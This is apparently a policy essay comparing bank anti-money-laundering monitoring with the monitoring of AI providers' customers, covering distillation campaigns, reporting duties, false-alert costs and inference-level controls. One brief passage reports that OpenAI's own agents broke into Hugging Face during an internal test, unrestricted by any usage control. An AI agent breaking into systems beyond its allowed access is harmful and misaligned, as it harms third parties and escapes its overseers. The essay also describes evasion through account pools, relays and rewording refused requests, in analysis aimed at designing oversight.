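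One laundering network moved more than $470 million through the bank, mostly as large cash deposits, and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000 to keep processing the deposits. The network did not need to split the cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and its deposits were far above it. Employees filed cash reports but failed to name the man who was bringing in the money.

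To find the problem at TD, an examiner had to start with a list of everything the bank processed and check which items the software covered. Confirming that TD had a monitoring programme would not have revealed the problem. Nor would good statistics on alerts, since a bank can review every alert on time while its software ignores most transactions.

### Defensive reporting and closed accounts

Most banks have reason to report too much rather than too little. Greg Baer, the head of a banking association, told the Senate in January 2018 that compliance officers had strong incentives to produce as many alerts and reports as possible, because high numbers made the bank look diligent. He added that no bank appeared to have been punished for filing too many (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). A bank that fails to file a report may have to explain itself if the customer turns out to be a criminal, whereas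 an unnecessary report takes only some staff time.

The industry calls this defensive reporting. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* describes clear writing and complete boxes as the usual test of a report's quality. Examiners who use this test can do little to discourage defensive reporting. The number of suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, but some of the increase may reflect more fraud, so the totals don't show how much of it is defensive.

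A bank can also protect itself by dropping customers. Suppose a small money transmitter earns its bank $1,000 a year. If staff time costs $50 an hour, one suspicious activity report that takes 21.41 hours costs about $1,070, more than the year's income. The bank may then close the accounts of all small money transmitters, whatever their individual records. Charities that work in war zones and banks in poor countries have lost accounts this way. Honest account holders suffer most, and some of their customers turn to informal channels that no bank monitors.

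Account closures have become a political issue in the United States. In 2026, regulators adopted rules that bar them from pressing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views, or solely because they run a lawful but unpopular business. In November, Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* that the OCC, which supervises national banks, had identified problematic closures at nine large banks. The rules address pressure from officials, but a bank that loses money on a risky customer still has a reason to close the account.

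### Moving beyond automated alerts

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, argues that banks should cut back on monitoring that has little value and do more targeted investigation. Its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* says there is no reliable evidence that the growth in suspicious activity reports has produced a proportionate increase in useful information. The group wants banks to drop rules that rarely find anything, concentrate on the government's priorities, and learn from police feedback which reports helped.

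The second statement, the Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, accepts that a better system may miss things the old one caught. Suppose a bank has 1,000 launderers among its customers. Its old rules flag 25,000 customers, including 500 of the launderers, and a new model flags 5,000, including 450. Precision, the share of flagged customers who are launderers, rises from 2% to 9%. Recall, the share of launderers that the system flags, falls from 50% to 45%. The bank misses 50 more launderers but has 20,000 fewer customers to investigate, and its staff might well find more than 50 others in the time saved.

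No bank knows how many launderers use it, so it can measure recall only against the cases it has already found. A model trained on old reports may mostly learn what the bank used to consider suspicious. The Wolfsberg Group suggests checking against cases that came from other sources, such as referrals by branch staff, and testing entirely new models instead of slightly lowering the old thresholds. The group's members would save money if regulators agreed with it. Examiners would have to distinguish a bank that drops a rule because the evidence shows it is useless from one that, like TD, leaves transactions unmonitored to hold down costs.

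US regulators have largely accepted the case for change. In October 2025, FinCEN said that banks needn't conduct a separate review of a customer after filing a report, or document every decision not to file. In April 2026 it proposed to judge programmes more by how effective they are and how useful their information is to police, though Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the basic structure would stay the same. In July the Federal Reserve proposed concentrating enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures. This could reduce defensive reporting if examiners do stop penalising isolated mistakes.

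The Treasury is also considering raising reporting thresholds and giving some credit to banks that have known a customer for a long time, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. A long history is useful evidence about a family bakery, but giving credit for it would also make an old company with a clean account more valuable to a launderer looking to buy one. In November 2026, FinCEN withdrew a plan to collect identifying information on smaller cross-border payments (Keely, 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

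Since February 2026, banks no longer have to check who owns a business customer again each time it opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt the earlier information or their own risk procedures require it. FinCEN proposed in November to make this change permanent and to let banks get ownership information from third parties if the customer certifies it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). These repeat checks probably caught few criminals. The more serious loss came in August, when FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. A complete register would have let investigators compare its records with what a customer told its bank.

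## Applying bank monitoring to AI providers

American law requires banks to monitor their customers. AI providers do much of the same work voluntarily and could stop at any time. The table compares how banks and AI providers carry out each step.

| Step at a bank | Closest equivalent at an AI provider | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer file | Payment details, plus identity, ownership or purpose for some customers | Partly exists |
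| Transaction record | Token counts for every request and the text of many | Exists |
| Alert | Classifier flags and unusual traffic | Exists |
| Investigation | Staff review of some flagged accounts | Exists, but error rates are unpublished |
| Suspicious activity report | Referrals to police, letters to officials, public threat reports | Voluntary, except for child abuse images |
| Receiving agency | None for misuse in general | Missing |
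| Feedback | Occasional public warnings | Mostly missing |

Ansari considers bank monitoring a closer model for inference than drug-safety or aviation reporting, and draws three lessons from it. Checking customers is feasible even for a system that handles individual transactions, reporting thresholds need regular adjustment, and international bodies need to coordinate the response to evasion across borders. The first lesson seems too optimistic for now, because most AI providers, unlike banks, don't know the name behind every account.

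### Reports that nobody has to make

In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. It told the *Financial Times* that it had also reported the activity to the US government, according to *Veliki propust SAD-a* in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list. This is the closest equivalent to a bank's suspicious activity report that an AI company has publicly described.

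But OpenAI decided for itself whether to report, when, and how much to include. It also told a newspaper about the report, which a bank is not allowed to do. The disclosure gave Alibaba a chance to dispute the accusation, but it would have been a mistake if investigators had wanted to watch the accounts for longer.

A presidential memorandum of June 5 encouraged this kind of cooperation by directing agencies to develop partnerships with companies against distillation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Partnerships can work without a standard form, a deadline or a duty to report, so they leave most of the decisions with the companies. In September, the agencies issued a joint statement accusing Chinese firms of distillation "at an industrial scale" (Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026)).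 This gave providers feedback on which companies the government suspected, though a provider would also want to know which of its own reports had helped.

Companies have more reason to report some harms than others. Distillation costs them money and helps their competitors, and OpenAI has publicly accused two competitors of it this year. It wrote to the House of Representatives about DeepSeek in February, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) covered its allegation against Moonshot in September. Scammers who pay their bills cost a provider much less. OpenAI does publish reports on scams too, but a government that relied on voluntary reports would probably get a distorted picture of misuse.

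The consequences for the accused can be serious. The Atlantic Council reported that in July, after speculation about how Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model, the US Treasury Secretary announced an investigation into Chinese intellectual property theft, with possible sanctions.

### The missing duty and the missing agency

According to *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), US law lets AI companies report dangerous customers to the authorities but doesn't clearly require it. For example, a provider can disclose communications without a court order if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

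Child abuse images are the main exception. Online services that find them must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit. But the services don't have to search for the images. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, and courts might treat a company legally required to search as the government's agent. One appeals court upheld the reporting duty because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching."

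If companies must report only what they find, they have a reason not to look. An AI provider could avoid having to file many reports by offering zero data retention to more customers, some of whom already want it.

The Bank Secrecy Act imposes broader duties, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. De Mello Barreto explains that the Court did so partly because officials still needed legal process to get the records and because the rules covered specific kinds of transaction. Courts may be stricter about conversations with an AI model. In 2018 the Supreme Court protected phone location data because of how much it reveals about a person's life, and a year of chatbot conversations could reveal more. De Mello Barreto suggests that a monitoring law could cover only attempts at catastrophic misuse, set deletion dates, and bar police from using the data for lesser offences.

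Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in summer 2026 would require reports, but mainly about models. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as the theft of a model's weights, a model's attempt to evade human control, or the discovery that a model could help people make weapons. These reports might identify a customer, because developers would have to name any known or suspected "threat actor". The four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also concern the model, or harm that has already happened. Neither bill's definition of a reportable incident covers a case in which a provider notices a customer planning an attack and closes the account in time.

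The first bill borrows a sensible idea from aviation, where investigators learn more if airlines don't risk punishment by reporting an incident. Under the bill, the government couldn't use a developer's report to regulate or penalise that developer, but could fine it up to $2 million a day for failing to report.

A case in Canada shows why the threshold for reporting matters as much as the quality of detection. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems and staff identified a ChatGPT user whose activity concerned violence, and the company banned the account. It didn't tell the police because the activity fell short of its internal test of an "imminent" threat (Global News, *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*). In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since said that it would refer the same account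 to the police under its revised rules (Bruno, 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). A better classifier would not have helped, since OpenAI had already found the account. Bruno rightly warns against assuming that a report would have prevented the attack.

Under Canadian privacy law, a company "may" disclose such information. British Columbia asked for a national reporting threshold, but the federal government left it out of Bill C-34, its online safety bill. The responsible minister called a duty to inform the authorities "a different step" and blamed the failure on human error at OpenAI (Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026)). At the end of September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant the existing bill (The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address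 AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026)).

### What false alerts would cost

If a law made providers report customers, most of the work would go into reviewing false alerts. The table compares two false alarm rates for the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 90% of the malicious ones. The assumptions are that each alert takes a reviewer 30 minutes, at $60 an hour, and that reviewers report 90% of the malicious accounts they see and, by mistake, 5% of the honest ones.

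| | 1% of honest accounts flagged | 0.1% of honest accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.9% | 8% |
| Review time | 5,045 hours | 545 hours |
| Cost of review | $303,000 | $33,000 |
| Reports after review | 581 | 131 |
| Share of reports that are right | 14% | 62% |

A large provider could easily afford to do this once. If its software checked every account weekly and flagged a different 1% of honest customers each time, the provider would need about 130 reviewers, costing nearly $16 million a year. Large AI companies could afford that too, but a small app maker with the same duty probably couldn't.

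The results in this example depend heavily on human review, which might be less accurate than assumed. Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026), in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders*, argue that when bank staff face many alerts from software they don't fully understand, the software's output can predetermine their decisions. If the reviewers in the first column passed on half of the honest accounts instead of 5%, they would send about 5,080 reports, and fewer than 2% of those would be correct.

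Writing the reports could take longer than reviewing the alerts. Large banks estimated that each of their reports takes 21.41 hours, and at that rate 581 reports would take over 12,000 hours. Bank reports need a written account of what happened, and *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) notes that FinCEN gives no guidance on how to include a model's scores. An AI provider would face the same problem whenever its evidence was a classifier's score.

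*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi et al., 2025) proposes having AI agents draft bank reports for human investigators to correct. This could save a lot of time, but it could also make over-reporting worse, because the effort of writing a report is one of the few things that stop a cautious company from reporting everyone.

### Where the comparison fails

Money gives banks a common unit, so a rule can sensibly ignore small sums. AI use has no such unit. Banks generally have to report suspicious transactions starting at $5,000. That amount would buy 250 million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5, but a single dangerous answer of 1,000 tokens would cost two cents, so a minimum amount would exclude the cases that most deserve a report.

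Suspicion is also harder to define for AI providers than for banks. A bank reports possible crimes, as well as activity outside a customer's normal business that has no reasonable explanation (Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings*). Most worrying questions to an AI model are legal to ask. Distillation breaks most providers' terms of service, which isn't usually a crime, though opening thousands of accounts under false names may well be fraud. Lawmakers would have to specify which of these a law covered. Few AI customers have told their provider what their normal business is, so providers often can't judge whether a request is unusual for that customer.

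An AI provider can often read what a customer plans to do, whereas a bank sees only the payment. This is the main advantage of AI monitoring over bank monitoring, because a customer's messages can show, for example, why they want to know how a lock works. Access to those messages also makes a mistaken report much more harmful, because the report might quote what somebody wrote about their marriage or medication, whereas a bank's might describe three cash deposits.

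Timing is different too. Criminals launder money after a crime, so a report that arrives 30 days later can still help the police trace the money. People ask an AI model for help before they act, and an intruder could finish an attack on a company long before a 30-day report arrived. An AI scheme would need a fast route for urgent cases, and officials on duty to act on them.

Bank-style secrecy would also conflict with the privacy systems that OpenAI and Anthropic have designed for business customers, because both systems alert the customer. A suspected customer would get a warning before anyone could report it, and OpenAI would have to ask that customer for the text it needed to describe in its report.

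Finally, AI companies have no shared identifier for customers. Banks can search for a name and date of birth, but an AI provider may know only an e-mail address. A person banned by one company can open an account at another the same day.

### Where it fits best

Bank monitoring suits bulk extraction better than most kinds of misuse, because the harm grows with volume. Someone might be able to train a competing model on millions of answers from Claude, but not on a few. Bank monitoring also suits account pools, which are the counterpart of structuring, the practice of splitting transactions to avoid reporting thresholds. In both cases, investigators can learn a lot from payments and traffic without reading much text.

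Bank-style monitoring also suits repeated attempts after a refusal, because each refusal is a dated event, like a deposit. A customer who rewords the same request 200 times is probably doing so deliberately. But the provider has to read the requests to know that they are versions of one another, and safety researchers also reword refused requests in the same way.

These patterns can also reduce false alerts, because the provider can apply its detector to a smaller group. Suppose that 10,000 of the million accounts show signs of belonging to a pool, and that 80 of the 100 malicious accounts are among them. A detector with the same 90% and 1% rates would flag 72 malicious accounts and 99 honest ones. About 42% of its alerts would be right, instead of 0.9%, and a reviewer could check all 171 in about two weeks. However, the provider would find 72 malicious accounts instead of 90. The calculation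 assumes that honest accounts in the group trigger the detector no more often than others, which wouldn't be true of a class of students working on the same assignment.

Even when an alert is correct, the name on the account may not reveal who used the model. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes relays run from a Beijing office building through accounts registered abroad. A report on one of those accounts might identify only a person who sold their identity.

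### Three ways to design reporting

A government could make providers report every customer above a volume threshold, as banks report large cash transactions. It could instead make them report only customers they find suspicious. Or it could let companies share technical indicators, such as the addresses of relays, without sending routine reports to the state.

| Test | Volume threshold | Reports on suspicion | Shared indicators |
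|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Fails unless providers link accounts | Can cover a whole pool once one provider finds it | Can expose a pool spread over several companies |
| Over-reporting | Reports many successful businesses | Likely if only missed cases bring penalties | Few reports, but one error can spread |
| Privacy | Names and amounts, mostly of honest customers | Text about fewer people, possibly kept for years | Little text, but customers may not know |
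| Research | Reports large studies | Could put safety researchers in police files | Could cut a researcher off from several models |

The volume threshold works worst because it would miss accounts that each spend little. At 1,000 output tokens per exchange and Opus 5.5's price, the average account in the alleged Alibaba campaign would have spent only about $16 a month on output. The 25,000 accounts together would have spent nearly $390,000 a month, so a much higher threshold could catch them if the provider had already linked them, but then it wouldn't need the threshold to find them. A $5,000 threshold would also flag a researcher who spent $6,000 testing ten kinds of request for rare failures. Providers can still use volume internally as a reason to look at an account more closely.

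Of the three designs, only reports on suspicion would bring in the police when someone is planning violence. They are also the easiest to abuse and the hardest to correct. Pavlidis and colleagues describe how, under secrecy rules, institutions can watch bank customers who can't question them in return, and the same would happen to AI users. Bruno expects that a rule requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police. A law could reduce both problems by covering only a few severe harms, protecting companies that investigate properly and decide not to report, and having an independent body delete reports that lead to no further action.

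Researchers would need protection too. A provider could treat the testing described in a researcher's registered plan as expected activity on that account, just as a bank expects large cash deposits from a supermarket. This would help people in an approved programme more than independent critics who haven't registered.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In an earlier case, in autumn 2024, Microsoft's security team noticed accounts, possibly linked to DeepSeek, taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and both companies blocked them, The Decoder reported. But sharing only helps companies block accounts. They cannot arrest anyone, and each can still ignore a warning about a profitable customer.

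The best starting point is probably to share indicators of extraction and account pools, and to require reports only for credible threats of serious violence, attacks on infrastructure and weapons capable of mass casualties. Those reports would need to go to an office that can call the local police at night. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal hub for AI incidents whose reports would state whether misuse was intentional, but collecting incidents for study is a different function from responding to urgent threats.

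Providers could test much of this before any law takes effect. They could run all three designs on the same year of stored records, including confirmed cases of abuse, and count how many of those cases each design would have caught and how many honest customers and known researchers it would have reported. If a volume threshold alone caught most of the confirmed cases, the argument against using one would be wrong. Providers could also have an independent body compare the accounts each has banned for abuse. A large overlap would favour shared indicators, while a small one would suggest that most offenders use a single provider and that sharing would achieve little.

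Reports filed on suspicion need a different test, because company records can't show what the police would have done with them. An agency could mix a few hundred reports with some alerts that reviewers had dismissed, give them to investigators without saying which were which, and record what the investigators found in each group. If the reports led to real threats no more often than the dismissed alerts did, sending more of them would only give investigators more to read.

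## How much AI use these controls reach

Tests on providers' stored records would cover only the AI use that passes through a provider's servers under a customer's account. A lot of inference falls outside this, because companies can run downloaded models on their own machines and the developers of the strongest models use them internally without customer accounts. The controls' effectiveness therefore depends on how much risky use is metered, meaning that somebody other than the user counts it and can stop it.

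### Metered and unmetered use

| Kind of use | Who counts it | What limits the volume | Who can read the text | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Provider or cloud | Rate limits, ramp limits and spend caps | Provider or cloud, with agreed exceptions | Provider or cloud |
| Consumer subscription | Provider | The plan's allowance | Provider | Provider |
| Reserved capacity | Provider or cloud | The throughput the customer bought | Provider or cloud, with agreed exceptions | Provider or cloud |
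| Open-weight model on rented chips | Data centre, in chips and hours | The size of the rental | Normally only the user | Data centre |
| Open-weight model on the user's own chips | Only the user | The speed of the chips | Only the user | Only the user |
| A developer's internal use | The developer | The developer's own rules | The developer | The developer |

Subscribers usually pay a flat fee, so providers limit them with a usage allowance instead of a spend cap, but can still ask them for ID or ban them. Customers with reserved capacity pay in advance for a fixed throughput, which Google sells by the week or month, according to Ansari. For these customers, high volume is an even weaker sign of misuse than usual, because they have already paid for the capacity and have good reason to use it fully.

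Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but use of these models is sometimes still metered because many people reach them through companies that host them and sell access by the token. The host can limit and log its customers' use like any other API provider, though the model's developer can't.

A data centre operator that rents out chips sees much less of how they are used, and even a small rental can generate many tokens. At the per-chip rate in the earlier 758-chip example, 16 H100s would generate about 42 billion tokens in 30 days, four times what a customer could buy from Claude Opus 5.5 under Anthropic's $200,000 cap. The rental would use only about 2% of the computing power at which the November export rule begins to apply.

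### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI combines many test results into its Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity as of October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model, and about seven months for reasoning about photos of half-assembled furniture. National Law Review reported that in May the US government's evaluators put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly eight months behind. The cybersecurity figure is the most useful of these for judging access controls, because providers restrict cyber capabilities more than most others. But an attacker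 only needs a model that can do a particular task, and an open-weight model may manage that task long before it catches up overall. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its business.

Traffic on the router OpenRouter shows how quickly customers can switch models. In addition to the 61% estimate for Chinese models in mid-2026, Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, puts Chinese open-source models at more than half of usage, up from a small fraction in March. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz (2026) puts the share of open-weight models from all countries at 69.1% in the latest week of data, counting only traffic that OpenRouter attributes to a named model.

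These figures cover only metered use, because every token passed through OpenRouter, which counted it and could have blocked the customer. They show customers moving away from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but they exclude models that people run on their own hardware. OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical, and Tunguz notes that open models still handle only a fraction of all inference.

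Spending gives a different picture. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the money, according to Fortune (2026). The average Anthropic token therefore cost about

(0.50 / 0.12) / (0.50 / 0.88) ≈ 7

times as much as the average token from everyone else. Customers still seem willing to pay for closed models when the work is hard, which is also where the risk of misuse is probably greatest.

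### Developers' own agents

Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents working at once on one platform. If each produced an average of 20 tokens a second, they would generate about 1.6 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is as much output as 155 customers would get if each used up the $200,000 cap on Opus 5.5. The speed is a guess, but internal use on this scale could easily exceed that of most customers, and it often involves models that nobody outside the company can buy.

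The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests, and no usage tier, spend cap or customer identity check restricted them.

A developer can restrict its own agents' permissions, keep them off the internet, monitor what they do and count their tokens more accurately than any regulator can. But it writes its own rules, and outsiders mostly learn about breaches from the developer or the victim. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are a better check on this internal use than any control in the customer tiers, although those at OpenAI see only parts of it.

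The EU's AI Act may already cover some internal AI use. Ansari cites an analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for such use, but adds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties would apply to individual inference requests.

### Ansari's feasibility study

Ansari's September 2026 study started with 27 candidate mechanisms and kept those that had academic support, were distinct from one another and had relevant evidence in the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or AWS. Documented absence of a product could count as evidence. Of the 20 mechanisms that remained, six monitor use, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits.

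Besides the fifteen rated "currently deployable", two need engineering work, two need research, and one, measuring the energy each request uses, is speculative.

The study then rates each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles. The adversary may be the developer, the deployer (the company that serves the model), the user, or a fine-tuner who changes the model by training it further. The ratings for rate limits are:

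| Adversary's capability | Developer | Deployer | User | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not applicable | Adequate | Adequate | Not applicable |
| Medium | Not applicable | Partial | Partial | Not applicable |
| High | Not applicable | Partial | Partial | Not applicable |

Rate limits are adequate in two cases, partial in four and not applicable in six. "Adequate" here applies only to bulk use, since a rate limit can't stop a single dangerous answer.

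The "partial" rating against a highly capable deployer seems too generous. Ansari argues that a state running models on its own infrastructure would still have to cross a commercial platform's boundary to reach commercial scale, but a state with enough chips and an open-weight model wouldn't have to send that platform any requests.

Other controls also weaken against better-resourced users. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability one and three against a highly capable one. Account identity and request tracing is adequate against the first, partially adequate against the second and inadequate against the third. That fits the distillation campaigns, whose operators could apparently get tens of thousands of accounts.

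### A working product and a trustworthy control

"Currently deployable" means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product, not that a regulator could rely on it. A regulator would need to know that the provider applies its rate limit to customers with negotiated terms, counts hidden tokens correctly and adds up usage across accounts with the same owner. A provider could get all three wrong and the limit would still work well enough for its purposes if the servers kept running and most customers were satisfied.

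Providers can also withdraw a product for commercial reasons. Ansari counts reports of capability tests as deployable, partly because OpenAI offered customers a tool for running such tests, but OpenAI had scheduled that tool to shut down on November 30, 2026. No independent body confirms the results, so the reports are only as reliable as the company that writes them.

Cryptography could supply some of the missing evidence. A protected area of a chip can sign a statement about the code it runs, which would let an outsider check which model handled a request. Ansari rates this as near-term because the hardware exists but providers don't offer the check through their inference APIs. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights, but computing one for the largest models takes far too long to be practical. Neither method would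 show who the customer was or whether two accounts belonged to the same person.

The study's ratings also call for some caution. The second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed with Ansari about rate limits, but nobody else checked the 240 adversary ratings, and some look odd. For example, token counting is rated inadequate against a low-capability deployer but partial against a medium-capability one, although a stronger adversary should be harder to stop. Ansari also used copies of the documentation from May 22, 2026, and searched them by keyword instead of reading them in full (the AWS guide alone is about 4,800 pages). OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the usage tiers described in those copies.

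The study also misleadingly cites Egan and Heim for the idea of rate limiting as a regulatory chokepoint. Their 2023 proposal for identifying cloud customers left inference out of its scope. They do argue that a cloud company can control how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time. Ansari's extension of this argument to rate limits on finished models is reasonable, but Egan and Heim did not make it themselves.

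These problems make the exact counts a poor basis for policy, but they don't undermine the main finding that the commercial parts exist while independent assurance is mostly absent. The companies' own documentation supports that finding.

### A few months' protection, or displacement

Controls that cover only some AI use can still help while only closed models have a dangerous capability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one would match it in October or early November, giving defenders about half a year to find and fix flaws before anyone could download an equivalent. The delay does little for defenders who don't use it, such as a hospital that installs no updates during those months.

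But strict controls could push risky users towards models that nobody monitors. Ansari cites an argument that restricting open-weight models without governing the hardware only displaces the risk. That argument concerns a different restriction, but closed providers could also displace risk by turning people away. The provider would then lose its record of their requests and any chance to warn the police.

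Which effect is larger depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose that 100 people are planning attacks. With loose checks, they all use a closed model, monitoring stops half of them, and 10% of the other 50 succeed, for five attacks. With strict checks, 20 give up, 60 switch to an open-weight model and 20 get through to the closed one, where monitoring again stops half and one succeeds. If a share *s* of those who switch succeed, strict checks lead to fewer attacks when

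1 + 60*s* < 5,

or when *s* is below about 6.7%. An open-weight model that gave them a 5% chance would bring the total to four attacks, so strict checks would help. One as good as the closed model would bring it to seven, so they would do harm.

The result also depends on monitoring. If the provider never caught anybody, loose checks would lead to ten attacks, and strict checks would lead to at most eight as long as the open-weight model was no better than the closed one. Displacement is therefore a serious drawback only for a provider that is good at catching misuse. Monitoring already fails to cover many of the customers who keep their text out of a provider's logs.

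There is little direct evidence on how many malicious users switch to open-weight models. The growth of these models on OpenRouter is a poor guide, because it began before the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos, and price explains much of it. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models. But thousands of people in China use unauthorised relay services to reach Claude even though they could legally download GLM or Kimi, so open-weight models evidently aren't a full substitute for everyone.

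How much displacement weakens these controls probably also depends on the harm. Someone who wants to train a model on Claude's answers can't get those answers from GLM, so displacement is hardly an objection to controls on distillation. A cheap open-weight model may already be good enough for a spammer, in which case limits on closed models will do little except move the spam elsewhere. For advanced cyberattacks, the case for restricting access changes with each model release. A provider has good reason to refuse unvetted customers a capability that no downloadable model has. Once a downloadable model has it, the provider may do more good by keeping suspicious customers on its own service, where it can watch them.
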